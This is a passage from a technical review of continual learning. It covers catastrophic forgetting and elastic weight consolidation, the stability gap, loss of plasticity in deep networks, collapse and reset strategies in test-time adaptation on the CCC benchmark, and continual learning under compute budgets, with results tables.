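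Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, objected that replay would need a store of examples that grows in proportion to the number of tasks. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato later got useful results from a store of fixed size, but replay still takes computation as well as memory. Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which keeps no old examples and instead penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for the old task. While the network learns task B after task A, training minimises

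$$L_B(w) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(w_i - a_i)^2.$$

Here $L_B$ is the ordinary loss on task B, $w_i$ is a weight, $a_i$ is its value at the end of task A, $F_i$ is its importance to task A, and λ sets how much the old task counts relative to the new one. The penalty acts like a spring that pulls each weight toward its old value, with a stiffer spring for more important weights.

The formula comes from treating training as a search for the most probable weights given the data. If the data for the two tasks are independent, Bayes' rule gives

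$$\log p(w \mid D_A, D_B) = \log p(D_B \mid w) + \log p(w \mid D_A) - \log p(D_B).$$

The first term on the right is the loss on task B with its sign reversed. The last does not depend on the weights, so everything that task A contributes is in the middle term. That term is too complicated to compute exactly, so Kirkpatrick and colleagues approximate it with a Gaussian centred on the old weights. Its width for weight i depends on $F_i$, the i-th diagonal entry of the Fisher information matrix. Near a minimum, $F_i$ measures how sharply the loss on task A rises when weight i moves, and calculating it takes little computation even for large networks.

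In the three-weight example, the importances are 1, 1 and 0, so EWC leaves w₁ and w₂ unchanged and changes only w₃. With an equal penalty on all three weights (λ = 3 in the table), the unit gets both answers wrong. However, EWC penalizes changes to each weight separately, so it would also resist the harmless exchange between w₁ and w₂ that replay produced.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested EWC on images of handwritten digits. For each new task, they chose a random order and rearranged the pixels of every image in that order. With plain training, the network forgot the first task as it learned the second. With an equal penalty on changing any weight, it forgot much less but couldn't learn the second task properly. With EWC, it learned the second task well and remembered the first, and its error grew only modestly as more tasks followed. Earlier attempts had used careful tuning and standard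 training methods, and achieved reasonable results on no more than two shuffles.

They also trained an agent on sets of ten Atari video games, returning to each game several times. Each game was worth at most 1 point, awarded for human-level play, so the maximum total was 10. The agent learned to play several games with EWC, but without it the agent never learned more than one, and its total stayed below 1. This test is weaker evidence for the penalty alone, because the agent also had a separate short-term replay memory for each game it recognised and a few weights reserved for each game.

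Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) repeated the digit experiments in a paper with the same title, using shuffled and rotated images. They confirmed that EWC causes much less forgetting than plain training and found that it slightly slows the learning of new tasks.

### Sharp drops just after a task begins

Researchers usually test a network on old tasks only after it has finished training on the latest one. De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022), in *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning*, tested networks on old tasks after every update. They found that networks trained with replay often forget a great deal at the start of a new task and then recover part of what they lost, a pattern they call the stability gap.

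De Lange and colleagues trained a network with replay on 100 classes of images, split into 20 tasks of five classes each. Its final average accuracy was 32.9%. They also recorded the network's lowest accuracy on each old task at any point after learning it, and these minimums averaged 0.5%. When they tested only every 1,000 updates, the minimums averaged 3.6%, so the less frequent tests missed the largest drops in accuracy.

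The largest fall in accuracy within ten consecutive updates averaged 56.6 points, far more than test noise could explain, even though a minimum taken over thousands of tests will be somewhat low by chance.

The gap widens as tasks become less alike. De Lange and colleagues trained a network on three tasks, rotating the digit images by a further fixed angle for each one, with 1,000 stored examples for replay. When they increased the angle from 10° to 80°, final average accuracy fell by only 6.6 points, while the average minimum fell from 94.3% to 69.2%. Judged by final accuracy alone, replay would seem to have coped well with the larger shift.

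Their explanation is that the network makes few errors on the stored examples by the end of the old task, so these examples contribute almost nothing to the first few updates on the new task, and the new data determine nearly all of the change. Those updates cause errors on the old examples, and only then is the gradient from these examples large enough to correct the errors. On this account, replay preserves old abilities at least partly through the network losing and relearning them.

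EWC has a similar weakness. Its penalty depends on how far the weights have moved, so the penalty's gradient is zero at the first update. De Lange and colleagues found a stability gap with EWC too, both on rotated digits and on a sequence of digit pairs. They also found one with Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's Gradient Episodic Memory, although that method is designed to reject updates that would raise the loss on stored examples. On the digit pairs, Gradient Episodic Memory had a larger gap than plain replay, which the explanation above does not fully account for.

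The gap may not matter for a model that trains offline and is used only after it has recovered. But a system that answers users while it learns would give them bad answers during the gap, and De Lange and colleagues warn that an attacker who controls the data stream could cause such drops in performance on purpose.

### Networks that gradually stop learning

A system can also fail to learn the new task. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained networks on much longer sequences of tasks than earlier researchers typically had, and found that networks trained with standard methods gradually lose the ability to learn.

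Their main image test, Continual ImageNet, uses photographs from 1,000 classes, which can form about half a million pairs. In each task, the network learns to tell two classes apart, such as cats and houses. It trains on 1,200 images, going through them 250 times, and is then tested on 200 new ones. Before the next pair, the experimenters reset the network's output layer but leave the rest as it was. Because the pairs come in random order, later tasks are no harder on average than earlier ones, so a lasting fall in accuracy means that the network has become worse at learning.

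With plain training, the networks reached up to 88% accuracy on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, their accuracy had dropped substantially at every learning rate tested, to near or below that of a linear network, which has no hidden layers. Well-tuned networks typically improved at first and declined only later, so a short experiment could have shown only the improvement.

In another experiment, Dohare and colleagues used CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 classes. They started an 18-layer network on five classes and added five at a time, continuing to train it on all the old ones. The task became harder with each addition, so they compared the network with one trained from scratch on the same classes. Earlier learning helped until there were 40 classes. By 100 classes, the older network's accuracy was 5% below that of the network trained from scratch, about the drop that removing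 a major technique such as batch normalisation would cause.

They also used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, to train a simulated four-legged robot, the ant, to walk forwards as fast and efficiently as possible. Every 2 million time steps they changed the friction between its feet and the floor to a value between 0.02 and 2.00, so the agent had to adapt its gait. The agent did well until the first change in friction, then got worse with each change.

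The agent failed even when the friction never changed. Its performance rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps the ant failed in every episode. Researchers typically stop such experiments at about 3 million steps, which helps explain why they had not noticed the collapse. One setting of the Adam optimiser, which turns gradients into weight updates, caused part of the failure by occasionally making those updates very large. Better settings helped, but the agent still lost much of its ability to learn. This evidence is harder to interpret than the evidence from images, because an agent that moves badly collects less useful data and may learn less for that reason alone.

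### Inactive units, large weights and falling rank

The architecture and training rule stay the same throughout a sequence of tasks, so whatever makes later learning harder must be in the weights. Dohare and colleagues trained networks on up to 800 successive shuffles of the digit images and found three changes in the weights that accompanied the decline in learning.

The networks used rectified linear units, which output zero whenever their total input is negative. A unit that outputs zero for every image is dead, because its gradient is zero and its incoming weights stop changing. At one learning rate, up to 25% of the units were dead after 800 tasks. The weights also kept growing, and large weights can slow training by making the curvature of the loss very uneven across directions.

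The effective rank of the hidden layers fell as well. This is a measure of how many distinct directions of variation a layer's outputs contain. If $p_k$ is the share of the k-th singular value in the sum of all the singular values, the effective rank is

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k\Big).$$

A layer with four equal singular values has an effective rank of 4. If instead one singular value accounts for 97% of their sum and the other three for 1% each, the effective rank is about 1.2, and most of the layer's units are nearly redundant.

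These three measures do not fully explain the loss of plasticity. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, left all three about the same as plain training did, but the network lost more plasticity than with plain training. The network lost almost no plasticity with Shrink and Perturb, which repeatedly shrinks the weights and adds a little random noise, even though the effective rank was lower than with plain training.

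### Continual backpropagation

Networks start with small random weights, which appear to make them easy to train. Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps restoring this condition in a small part of the network. After each ordinary update, it does the following:

1. It updates a utility score for every hidden unit. The score is a running average of the size of the unit's output multiplied by the total size of its outgoing weights: $u_i \leftarrow \eta\,u_i + (1-\eta)\,|h_i|\sum_k |w_{ik}|$, with η = 0.99.
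2. It adds a small fraction of the units that have passed a minimum age to a running count. When the count exceeds one, it selects the unit with the lowest score.
3. It gives that unit new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero, so the reset unit has no immediate effect on the layers above.
4. It protects the unit from another reset until it reaches the minimum age, because its score also starts at zero.

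Resets are rare. In the CIFAR-100 experiment, the program replaced about one of the 512 units in the last hidden layer every 200 updates.

Continual backpropagation did best on Continual ImageNet and eliminated the loss of plasticity on CIFAR-100. On the 5,000th ImageNet task, it reached its best accuracy after ten passes through the data, while a completely reset network needed about 125. Its final accuracy was only slightly higher than the reset network's, so most of the benefit was in speed.

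The results of Dohare and colleagues only partly support their conclusion that continued learning needs a random component as well as gradient descent. L2 regularisation, which pulls all weights towards zero and adds no randomness, also maintained plasticity on Continual ImageNet, the main image test, for at least 5,000 tasks. It did less well on the shuffled digits and on one of the other simulated robots. On the ant with constant friction, it prevented the collapse but kept the weights so small that the agent learned only a mediocre gait. The evidence for randomness is therefore strongest outside Continual ImageNet.

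For the ImageNet comparison, Dohare and colleagues chose the settings for each remedy by its average accuracy over all 5,000 tasks, which someone running a system in real time could not do. In the robot experiments, they always combined continual backpropagation with some L2 regularisation, because the results were otherwise highly sensitive to the settings.

### Later evidence on causes and remedies

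*Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World* (2025) tested four kinds of network, including a vision transformer, on 40 successive tasks of five classes each. Performance fell as frozen or duplicate units appeared, with differences between architectures. Duplicates are a problem because two units with the same incoming and outgoing weights get the same gradient, so ordinary updates cannot separate them. The experiments extend the finding to newer designs and suggest that loss of plasticity can start well before the thousandth task.

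The amount of plasticity a network loses may depend on how abruptly the tasks change. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) points out that most benchmarks switch tasks suddenly and argues that they may exaggerate the loss that would occur under realistic conditions. This is a serious concern for Continual ImageNet, where the classes can change from cats and houses to stop signs and school buses in a single step. Dohare and colleagues did find some loss under slower change. In a small regression problem, they flipped one input bit at a time at fixed intervals, and error eventually rose with all six activation functions they tried. But that network had only five hidden units, so the result is weak evidence of how a large network would respond to gradual change.

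Another possible cause of lost plasticity is a fall in the effective learning rate, which is how much an update changes what a network computes. In many networks with normalisation layers, the same step has less effect as the weights grow. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) reports that keeping this rate from falling too far reduces the loss of plasticity, and that raising it again can restore many of the conditions that help a network learn new features early in training. If so, some networks that seem to have stopped learning may only be taking steps that are too small.

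*Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning* (2025) tries to reduce plasticity loss by changing the activation function, which turns a unit's input into its output. It argues that the choice of function matters more when the data keep changing than in ordinary training. This is compatible with the regression experiment, in which networks lost plasticity with all six activation functions, but much less with some than with others.

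Researchers still do not agree on what causes loss of plasticity. *AltNet* (2025) concludes that none of the proposed internal signs explains it consistently across settings, and therefore measures plasticity by performance. Counting dead units may help diagnose a particular network, but it cannot replace testing whether the network still learns.

### Why the two failures need different tests

Kirkpatrick et al. and Dohare et al. both used digits with shuffled pixels. Kirkpatrick et al. retested the network on test images from earlier shuffles to measure what it remembered, while Dohare et al. measured online accuracy on each new shuffle without retesting earlier ones. A network could do well on the second test after forgetting all the earlier shuffles, or remember every shuffle perfectly and still be unable to learn the next one.

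A forgetting test must measure performance on old tasks without retraining on them. A plasticity test needs either new tasks of constant difficulty or, for comparison, a fresh network trained on the same data. In the CIFAR-100 experiment, Dohare and colleagues kept training on the old classes so that forgetting would not affect the comparison, and they compared the network with a fresh one to account for the task's growing difficulty.

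Loss of plasticity can also depend on the number of tasks. The survey *Class-Incremental Learning* found that plain fine-tuning had the best intransigence scores, which seems to contradict the finding that plain training loses plasticity. But Dohare and colleagues note that the loss may not occur over a small number of tasks, so a method that is the quickest to learn the tenth task can still be among the slowest to learn the thousandth.

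Slow relearning of an old task is ambiguous too, because the network may have kept little of the old knowledge or may have become slow to learn anything. To tell these apart, an experimenter could also give the network an unfamiliar task of similar difficulty and train a fresh network on both tasks.

A remedy for forgetting can worsen loss of plasticity, and vice versa. EWC restricts changes to important weights, and each new task adds further restrictions. Continual backpropagation scores units by their use on current data, so it can reset a unit that matters only for an old task. Dohare and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not address forgetting, and suggest a longer-term measure of utility as a possible solution.

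Both failures occurred in the ant with constant friction. The agent forgot a gait it had learned, then failed to relearn one in the remaining 30 million steps, although it had needed only about 3 million to learn to walk when its network was new.

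## Adapting without labels over millions of images

In the experiments on forgetting and plasticity, the networks trained on correct labels or rewards, but a deployed model often gets neither. For example, a camera keeps producing images as fog comes in, with nobody to label them. Test-time adaptation updates the model using only these unlabeled images, so it could also serve as a stopgap when labels come late.

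A model that adapts without labels can gradually train itself into a worse state. Press and colleagues built the Continually Changing Corruptions benchmark (CCC) to test whether this happens over very long streams. Most of the methods they tested are based on one called Tent.

### How Tent learns from its own predictions

Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, adapt only a network's normalisation layers. Such a layer subtracts a mean from each channel of features and divides by a standard deviation, then multiplies the result by a learned scale and adds a learned shift. For each batch of images, Tent does the following:

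1. It calculates the means and standard deviations from the batch itself, replacing those stored from training.
2. It predicts a class for every image.
3. It computes the entropy of each prediction, $H = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$, where $p_c$ is the probability given to class c.
4. It adjusts the scales and shifts by one gradient step that lowers the entropy. The change takes effect from the next batch.

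The scales and shifts make up less than 1% of the network's parameters. Entropy is zero when a prediction puts all its probability on one class and highest when it spreads the probability evenly, so Tent makes the model more confident by lowering entropy. Wang and colleagues chose this objective because confident predictions are more often correct and because stronger corruption raises entropy. On ImageNet-C, Tent had a 44.0% error rate, compared with 49.9% for step 1 without any learning.

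The correct label appears nowhere in this procedure. With two classes, let p be the probability of the first class and $z = \ln(p/(1-p))$ its log-odds. Then

$$\frac{dH}{dz} = -z\,p(1-p).$$

Lowering the entropy therefore pushes z further from zero without changing its sign. If the model gives a blurred cat a 60% chance of being a dog, that image contributes an update towards a higher chance of "dog". Wang and colleagues note that the entropy of a single prediction can be minimised trivially by putting all the probability on the most likely class. They guard against this by making every image in the batch share the same adjustments. This works well if most predictions in the batch are right, but a model that gives every image the same label with full confidence also has zero entropy. Tent failed on one hard shift in the original experiments, raising the error from 71.3% to 79.8% when a model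 trained on handwritten digits had to read photographs of house numbers.

Press and colleagues reproduced a slower failure with two classes of points in a plane. They rotated the points slightly, added noise, and let Tent adjust the scales of a small classifier for 60,000 steps. With moderate noise, accuracy rose and stayed high. With much stronger noise, nearly at right angles to the direction that separates the classes, accuracy rose and then collapsed. Relying on the noisy direction made predictions more confident, so Tent kept adjusting the scales after reaching a good solution. The data did not change during the run, so a model can collapse without further shift.

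In *Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios*, Hoang, Vo and Do (2023) simulate how errors can build on each other. Their classifier sorts numbers into two clusters and moves the centre of each cluster towards the average of the items it has just put there. If a share ε of the items labelled 0 really belongs to cluster 1, the centre of cluster 0 drifts a fraction ε of the way towards cluster 1 and stops. It goes further only if ε rises, for example because the displaced centre attracts more wrong items. If ε keeps rising, one cluster eventually covers all the data and the classifier never uses the other label. Hoang and colleagues set the error rate themselves by flipping labels, so the simulation shows what growing errors lead to, but not how often errors grow in a real network.

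### How the benchmark works

Early tests of adaptation reset the model before each corruption in ImageNet-C. A later version, Concatenated ImageNet-C (CIN-C), joined the 15 corruptions at full severity into one stream of 750,000 images. Press and colleagues saw three problems with CIN-C. It was too short to show whether some methods would collapse, its corruptions differed greatly in difficulty, and it switched between them abruptly, whereas changes such as dusk or dust building up on a lens are gradual.

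A CCC run has 7.5 million images, ten times as many. Every image gets two corruptions, such as motion blur and Gaussian noise, each with a severity between 0 and 5. At each step, the program either lowers the outgoing corruption's severity by 0.25 or raises the incoming one's by 0.25. When the outgoing corruption reaches zero, a third corruption starts to replace the incoming one.

The program chooses these steps to keep the difficulty constant. Press and colleagues first applied each combination of corruptions and severities to 5,000 images and measured the accuracy of a frozen ResNet-50 on the results, using more than 463 million corrupted images in total. They then picked paths along which that accuracy stays close to a target of 34% (easy), 17% (medium) or 2% (hard). Each step lasts 1,000, 2,000 or 5,000 images, depending on the run. These three step lengths and three orderings of the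 corruptions give nine runs per difficulty and 27 in all.

### Results with ResNet-50

The table gives mean accuracy in percent. Random guessing among the 1,000 classes would score 0.1%.

| Method | CIN-C | CCC easy | CCC medium | CCC hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 18.0 | 34.1 | 17.3 | 1.5 |
| Per-batch normalisation only | 31.5 | 42.6 | 27.9 | 6.8 |
| Tent | 15.6 | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
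| CoTTA | 34.0 | 14.9 | 7.7 | 1.1 |
| ETA | 43.8 | 41.4 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| EATA | 41.8 | 48.2 | 35.4 | 8.7 |
| RDumb | 46.5 | 49.3 | 38.9 | 9.6 |

CoTTA learns from a slowly changing copy of the model and restores 0.1% of the weights to their original values at every step. ETA is a form of Tent that ignores images with uncertain predictions and images whose predictions resemble earlier ones. EATA adds a penalty for moving important weights away from their starting values, much like elastic weight consolidation. RDumb is ETA, but it resets all the weights to their original values every 1,000 steps, or 64,000 images.

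Per-batch normalisation, the most informative row after the frozen model, applies only Tent's first step. It computes means and standard deviations from the current batch and then discards them, so it treats the 100,000th batch exactly as it would have at the start, and no error can accumulate. Tent uses the same normalisation, so the fall from 42.6% to 3.9% on the easy split must come from the scales and shifts it learned.

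This row also shows that normalisation without any learning gives between half and two-thirds of RDumb's gain over the frozen model. Avoiding collapse is therefore a lower standard than matching normalisation alone. Hoang and colleagues' own method, PeTTA, restrains its updates when the model drifts too far from its starting point. In a later replication it beat the frozen model on all three splits, but its scores of 36.9%, 22.6% and 6.0% were lower than those Press and colleagues had measured for normalisation alone.

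Normalisation does need a large enough batch. The same replication, in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (Lim, Hwang and Lee, 2026), used batches of four images on one easy run. The three adaptive methods compared scored between 17% and 26%, well below the 34% of a frozen model. Averages over four images are probably too noisy to normalise with.

Among the earlier methods in the comparison, only EATA and per-batch normalisation stayed more accurate than the frozen ResNet-50 on every split. Lim and colleagues did not reproduce EATA's advantage on the hard split, where they measured 0.82% accuracy for EATA and 1.27% for the frozen model. Press and colleagues had measured 8.7% for EATA on the same split. The cause of the difference is unclear, but Press and colleagues had changed how EATA calculates the importance of each weight, because the official code used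 clean ImageNet images that a deployed model should not have.

EATA also fell below the frozen model when Press and colleagues replaced ResNet-50 with a vision transformer (ViT). On the medium split, EATA scored 38.5%, while the frozen ViT scored 42.0% and RDumb 50.2%. Doubling the strength of EATA's penalty lowered its score to 16.5%. A strong enough penalty should keep the weights near their starting values and restore the frozen model's behaviour, so the drop suggests that the updates had become unstable.

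Press and colleagues define collapse broadly enough to include both a model with 38.5% accuracy, which is still usable, and Tent at 1.4%, which is not. Hoang and colleagues define it more narrowly, as a state in which the model stops predicting some classes that still occur, and they say the model cannot recover from it without a full reset. RDumb can also score below a frozen model, although Press and colleagues found this in only one of the nine architectures they tried. With that architecture, a Swin transformer, RDumb reached 8.0% on the hard split and the frozen model reached 9.3%.

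### What the shorter stream had hidden

ETA came second on CIN-C and showed no sign of failing. It scored 1.1% on the medium split of CCC, which at the middle speed has about the same difficulty and rate of change as CIN-C. CoTTA's accuracy was falling on CIN-C but was still well above the frozen model's when the stream ended. EATA with a ViT beat the frozen model on CIN-C by 4.3 points. Each time, a researcher who had only CIN-C, the shorter stream, would have recommended a method that later failed.

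Constant difficulty matters because accuracy on CIN-C varies with the current corruption, so a drop may mean that the model is deteriorating or that the next corruption is harder. The order of corruptions also affects adaptation. Tent's score had a standard deviation of 3.5 points across orderings of CIN-C, but only 0.6 across the runs of the easy split. When the frozen model's accuracy is nearly flat, a lasting decline in the adapting model's accuracy is much easier to interpret.

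Even a long test may not reveal collapse if the task is too easy. Press and colleagues ran Tent on CIFAR-10-C, a dataset of small corrupted images in ten classes, and it had not collapsed after 100 million images. On the same dataset, however, Hoang and colleagues found that a method called RoTTA helped during the first few passes, but had a higher error than the frozen model within 20. Their streams cluster images by class, so a batch may contain only a few classes, which could explain why RoTTA failed even on these small images.

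### Why resetting works and what it costs

On corruptions set aside for tuning, ETA's accuracy peaked after about 12,500 images, or 200 steps, and then fell more slowly than it had risen. A reset therefore causes a short period of poor predictions. The exact reset interval made little difference once it was long enough. When Press and colleagues tried several intervals on these corruptions, accuracy was 42.1% with a reset every 125 steps, 46.7% with one every 1,000 and 46.4% with one every 2,000.

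*ReservoirTTA* (2025) offers a partial theory of why long runs are dangerous. If each update has learning rate η and the gradients have average variance $\bar V$, the variance of the weights after t updates is about

$$\mathrm{Var}[\theta_t] \approx t\,\eta^2\,\bar V.$$

A CCC run has about 117,000 updates, so the weights end with 117 times the variance they had after 1,000. Resetting the weights every 1,000 steps caps this growth, as does mixing the original weights back in after every update. If the mixture keeps a share α of the updated weights, the variance cannot exceed $\eta^2 \bar V \alpha^2/(1-\alpha^2)$. For α = 0.99, this limit equals the variance after 49 updates without mixing. This analysis assumes that the weights move towards a good solution on average, with random variation around it. In Press and colleagues' two-class example, the weights moved steadily towards a bad solution,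 which a cap on random variation would not necessarily prevent.

Lim and colleagues measured the immediate effect of RDumb's resets on the hard split by comparing accuracy in the ten batches before each reset with accuracy in the ten after. About 40% of the resets lowered accuracy, by 11.55 points on average, and the rest raised it by 4.32 points. Averaged over all resets, accuracy fell by about 2 points, and the benefit came from preventing later collapse. After a harmful reset, the model needed 214 batches on average to regain its earlier accuracy, about a fifth of the time until the next reset.

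### Resetting only when something looks wrong

Two papers from 2026 replace the fixed schedule with a warning signal. Such a signal is hard to find because there are no labels to check the model's predictions against. The size of the model's weights can't serve as an early warning, since Press and colleagues found that the weights grew conspicuously only after accuracy had collapsed.

*RDumb++* (Mishra, 2026) monitors the entropy of the model's predictions and resets the model when the entropy moves too many standard deviations from its recent average. On the medium split, this raised mean accuracy from RDumb's 41.6% to 44.2%. Nearly all the gain came from faster streams. Accuracy rose from 37.4% to 43.1% at the fastest speed, and from 44.7% to 45.2% at the slowest. Partial resets, which average the current weights with the original ones, did no better overall than RDumb.

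These results need replication. Each run used one million images instead of 7.5 million, so the results are weak evidence about performance on the very long streams that CCC was built for. The paper's conclusion claims a gain of 3 to 5 points, but its main table shows a gain of at most 2.6. Partial resets scored 44.3% in a separate test, although both versions are at about 41.7% in the main table.

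Lim and colleagues' method, Adaptive and Selective Reset (ASR), looks for predictions that are concentrating on a few classes:

1. It averages the network's raw class scores over a batch, converts them to probabilities $\hat p_c$ and computes the concentration $C = \sum_c \hat p_c \ln \hat p_c$. With 1,000 classes, C runs from −6.9 for an even spread to 0 when everything goes to one class.
2. It compares C with a running average of earlier values.
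3. If C is higher, it resets the layers nearest the output, where damage from wrong labels tends to begin. It always resets at least half of the layers, and more if C is far above the average.
4. A penalty then pulls the weights that mattered most for earlier conditions back towards their previously adapted values.

They added ASR and RDumb to the same underlying methods, including ETA and ROID. ROID already mixes in the original weights after every update. The table gives mean accuracy on CCC in percent.

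| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 33.89 | 16.87 | 1.27 |
| ETA | 43.24 | 19.03 | 0.32 |
| ETA with RDumb | 49.47 | 39.42 | 9.77 |
| ETA with ASR | 51.20 | 41.88 | 17.10 |
| ROID | 49.88 | 40.47 | 12.48 |
| ROID with RDumb | 49.69 | 40.05 | 15.41 |
| ROID with ASR | 51.41 | 42.80 | 22.21 |

ASR improves on RDumb by a large margin on the hard split, but by only about 2 or 3 points on the easy and medium splits, where RDumb does slightly worse than ROID on its own. Lim and colleagues tuned their settings on 5% of one hard run, which may have helped a little on that split, though they kept the same settings for the other benchmarks. With ROID, ASR took 0.200 seconds per batch, compared with 0.125 for RDumb, and *Revisiting Test Time Adaptation under Online Evaluation* found that simple, fast methods can outperform elaborate ones when the evaluation accounts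 for speed.

Both the timing of the resets and the use of partial resets contribute to the method's performance. On the hard runs used for this comparison, the full method scored 21.4%, compared with 17.2% using the best fixed interval (20,000 steps) and 16.0% using full resets. With an interval of 1,000 steps, which suited RDumb, the fixed-interval version scored below the frozen model on all three splits. An interval that works well for one adaptation method can therefore make another perform worse than a model that doesn't adapt.

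The benefit of a fixed reset schedule may also depend on the benchmark's regular timing. Lim and colleagues randomly varied how long each corruption lasted in the hard split. RDumb raised ROID's accuracy from 9.6% to 14.0% with regular timing but lowered it from 16.5% to 16.0% with random timing. ASR reached about 21% in both cases. This comparison used only one ordering of the corruptions.

The warning signal can be wrong, because predictions should concentrate on a few classes when most of the images belong to those classes. ASR's running average adjusts to a lasting imbalance, but a single unusual batch can still trigger a needless reset. In one experiment, Lim and colleagues lowered the threshold to cause more of these false alarms, and accuracy improved. They attribute this to lopsided predictions being bad training signals even when the model is healthy.

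### When old conditions return

A full reset discards whatever the model learned about fog, even what would help when fog returns. To measure this loss, Lim and colleagues repeated a sequence of four corruptions 20 times. Between the first and last rounds, accuracy rose from 35.3% to 38.0% with ROID, from 35.6% to 35.8% with RDumb, and from 35.7% to 43.0% with ASR.

In a version with less predictable changes, ROID with RDumb's resets mostly stayed near 37% accuracy but dropped to about 34% in rounds 4, 7, 10 and 13. A round lasts about 312 batches, so resets every 1,000 batches would fall in these rounds. ROID without resets stayed close to 37%. However, the whole stream had only 400,000 images, so the test could show the accuracy lost to resets but was too short to show whether ROID would eventually collapse without them.

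ASR's advantage almost disappeared on a similar stream of clip art, infographics, paintings and sketches. Accuracy in the last round was 46.3% with ASR, 45.6% with RDumb and 46.2% with plain ROID. The evidence for selective resetting therefore comes mainly from tests on artificial corruptions.

ReservoirTTA avoids the loss by keeping a separate set of adapted weights for each condition. It describes each batch by simple statistics from the early layers of another image network, which capture appearance more than content. If a batch matches no earlier condition, the program starts a new set by copying the existing one that gives the most confident and varied predictions. Otherwise it updates only the set for the closest match, so adapting to snow does not change the weights adapted to fog. Each set takes little memory because it contains only the weights that adapt, about 53,000 of ResNet-50's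 25.5 million.

In Lim and colleagues' tests, ReservoirTTA combined with EATA scored 51.5% on the easy split and 42.0% on the medium one, better than EATA with either RDumb or ASR. On the hard split it scored 7.6%, worse than both. ReservoirTTA combined with ETA, which has no penalty on changing the weights, averaged 1.15% on the hard split, slightly below the frozen model, so storing a model for each condition did not stop those models from collapsing.

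## Learning and adapting under limits on compute and time

Most tests of adaptation, including the Continually Changing Corruptions benchmark, and most experiments with labelled streams supply the next batch only after a method finishes its update, so being slow doesn't lower a method's score. In *Real-Time Evaluation in Online Continual Learning*, Ghunaim, Bibi and colleagues give the example of Twitter, where users posted about 350,000 messages a minute. If a model takes ten minutes to train on one minute of messages, about 3.1 million more arrive in the meantime, and an outdated version of the model has to classify them all.

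### A stream that keeps moving

Ghunaim and colleagues built this problem into a test using CLOC, a stream of 39 million dated photographs from Flickr. The task is to identify which of 712 regions each photograph comes from. At each time step, 128 new photographs arrive. The baseline is plain replay, which makes one weight update from the new photographs and 128 others drawn at random from a memory of 40,000.

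The stream runs at the fastest speed that plain replay can keep up with. A method that needs k times as much arithmetic as replay trains on one batch, misses the next k − 1, and predicts with its old weights until the update is finished. In the table, the share of batches used for training is 1/k.

| Method | What it adds to plain replay | Relative cost | Batches used for training | Online accuracy |
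|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain replay | – | 1 | 100% | 20.3% |
| ACE | a different loss for new and stored images | 1 | 100% | 19.4% |
| LwF | a penalty for departing from the old model's outputs | 1.33 | 75% | 18.7% |
| RWalk | a penalty for changing important weights | 2 | 50% | 16.1% |
| MIR | a search for the most useful images to replay | 2.5 | 40% | 11.9% |
| PoLRS | three copies of the model, to tune the learning rate | 3 | 33% | 13.6% |
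| GSS | a search for varied images to store | 6 | 17% | 9.1% |

Methods that need more compute are generally less accurate. Plain replay was also the most accurate with memories of 10,000 and 20,000 photographs, and on a stream twice as fast, where it too had to skip every other batch.

To measure how much of each competing method's deficit came from missed batches, Ghunaim and colleagues matched each method with a version of replay that missed the same batches and used the spare time for extra updates. These versions did worse than ordinary replay, but each still outperformed the method it was matched to, by at most 3.5 points. GSS was 11 points behind ordinary replay, so most of its deficit came from the batches it missed.

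A company could instead buy enough hardware for a slow method to keep up. Ghunaim and colleagues simulated this by slowing the stream until each method could train on every batch, and they let replay use the same computation for extra updates. Replay then beat GSS by 17 points, MIR by 11 and PoLRS by 9.5. RWalk beat replay only when replay made no extra updates. Replay's advantage was less consistent on small datasets. On a slow stream of CIFAR-100 images, LwF and MIR beat it by at most 0.36 points.

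### The same computation at every step

In *Computationally Budgeted Continual Learning*, Prabhu, Hammoud and colleagues (2023) gave every method the same computation per time step and let it store every image. They justify the unlimited storage by pointing out that it is much cheaper than training. Storing all of CLEAR, a large continual-learning dataset, on a commercial cloud service costs at most six cents a month, while one training run on it costs about $100.

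A fixed compute budget still limits how much past data a model can revisit. One of their streams starts with 1.2 million stored ImageNet images and adds 60,000 images from new classes at each of 20 steps. Each step allows 400 updates of 1,500 images, or 600,000 images in all. By the fifth step, the store holds 1.5 million images, so the model can train on at most 40% of them in that step.

Any extra calculation reduces the number of updates. Distillation, which trains a model to reproduce the outputs of an earlier version of itself, needs an additional pass through the network for each image, so it gets 267 updates per step instead of 400. Methods that score the stored images before choosing among them get 200.

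The baseline draws stored images at random, either uniformly or with equal numbers from each class. None of the more elaborate methods consistently beat it. One of the best distillation methods came close on the ImageNet streams, with an average accuracy of 54.9% to the baseline's 55.9% when new classes were mixed together, and 64.0% to 64.9% when they arrived one group after another. But on a stream of dated landmark photographs, it reached 26.4% and the baseline 35.7%.

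The size of the budget explains much of that difference. At the end of the landmark stream, distillation was 11.4 points behind when the budget allowed the baseline 40 updates per step, but only 3.9 points behind when it allowed the baseline 400. Distillation might catch up if the budget were larger still, so the result is evidence against it only when computation is scarce.

Using less computation per update did not guarantee high accuracy either. A model trained only on the newest images completely forgot the original ImageNet classes. Retraining only a network's last layer allowed three times as many updates, but final accuracy was 23.7 points lower than with full training. The gap shrank to 9.5 points for a network pretrained on a billion Instagram images as well as ImageNet. Retraining only the last layer of this second network also beat full training of the first, by 8.1 points on average.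 A team with little computation for updates may therefore gain more from a better starting model than from a better continual-learning method.

### Small memories and scarce labels

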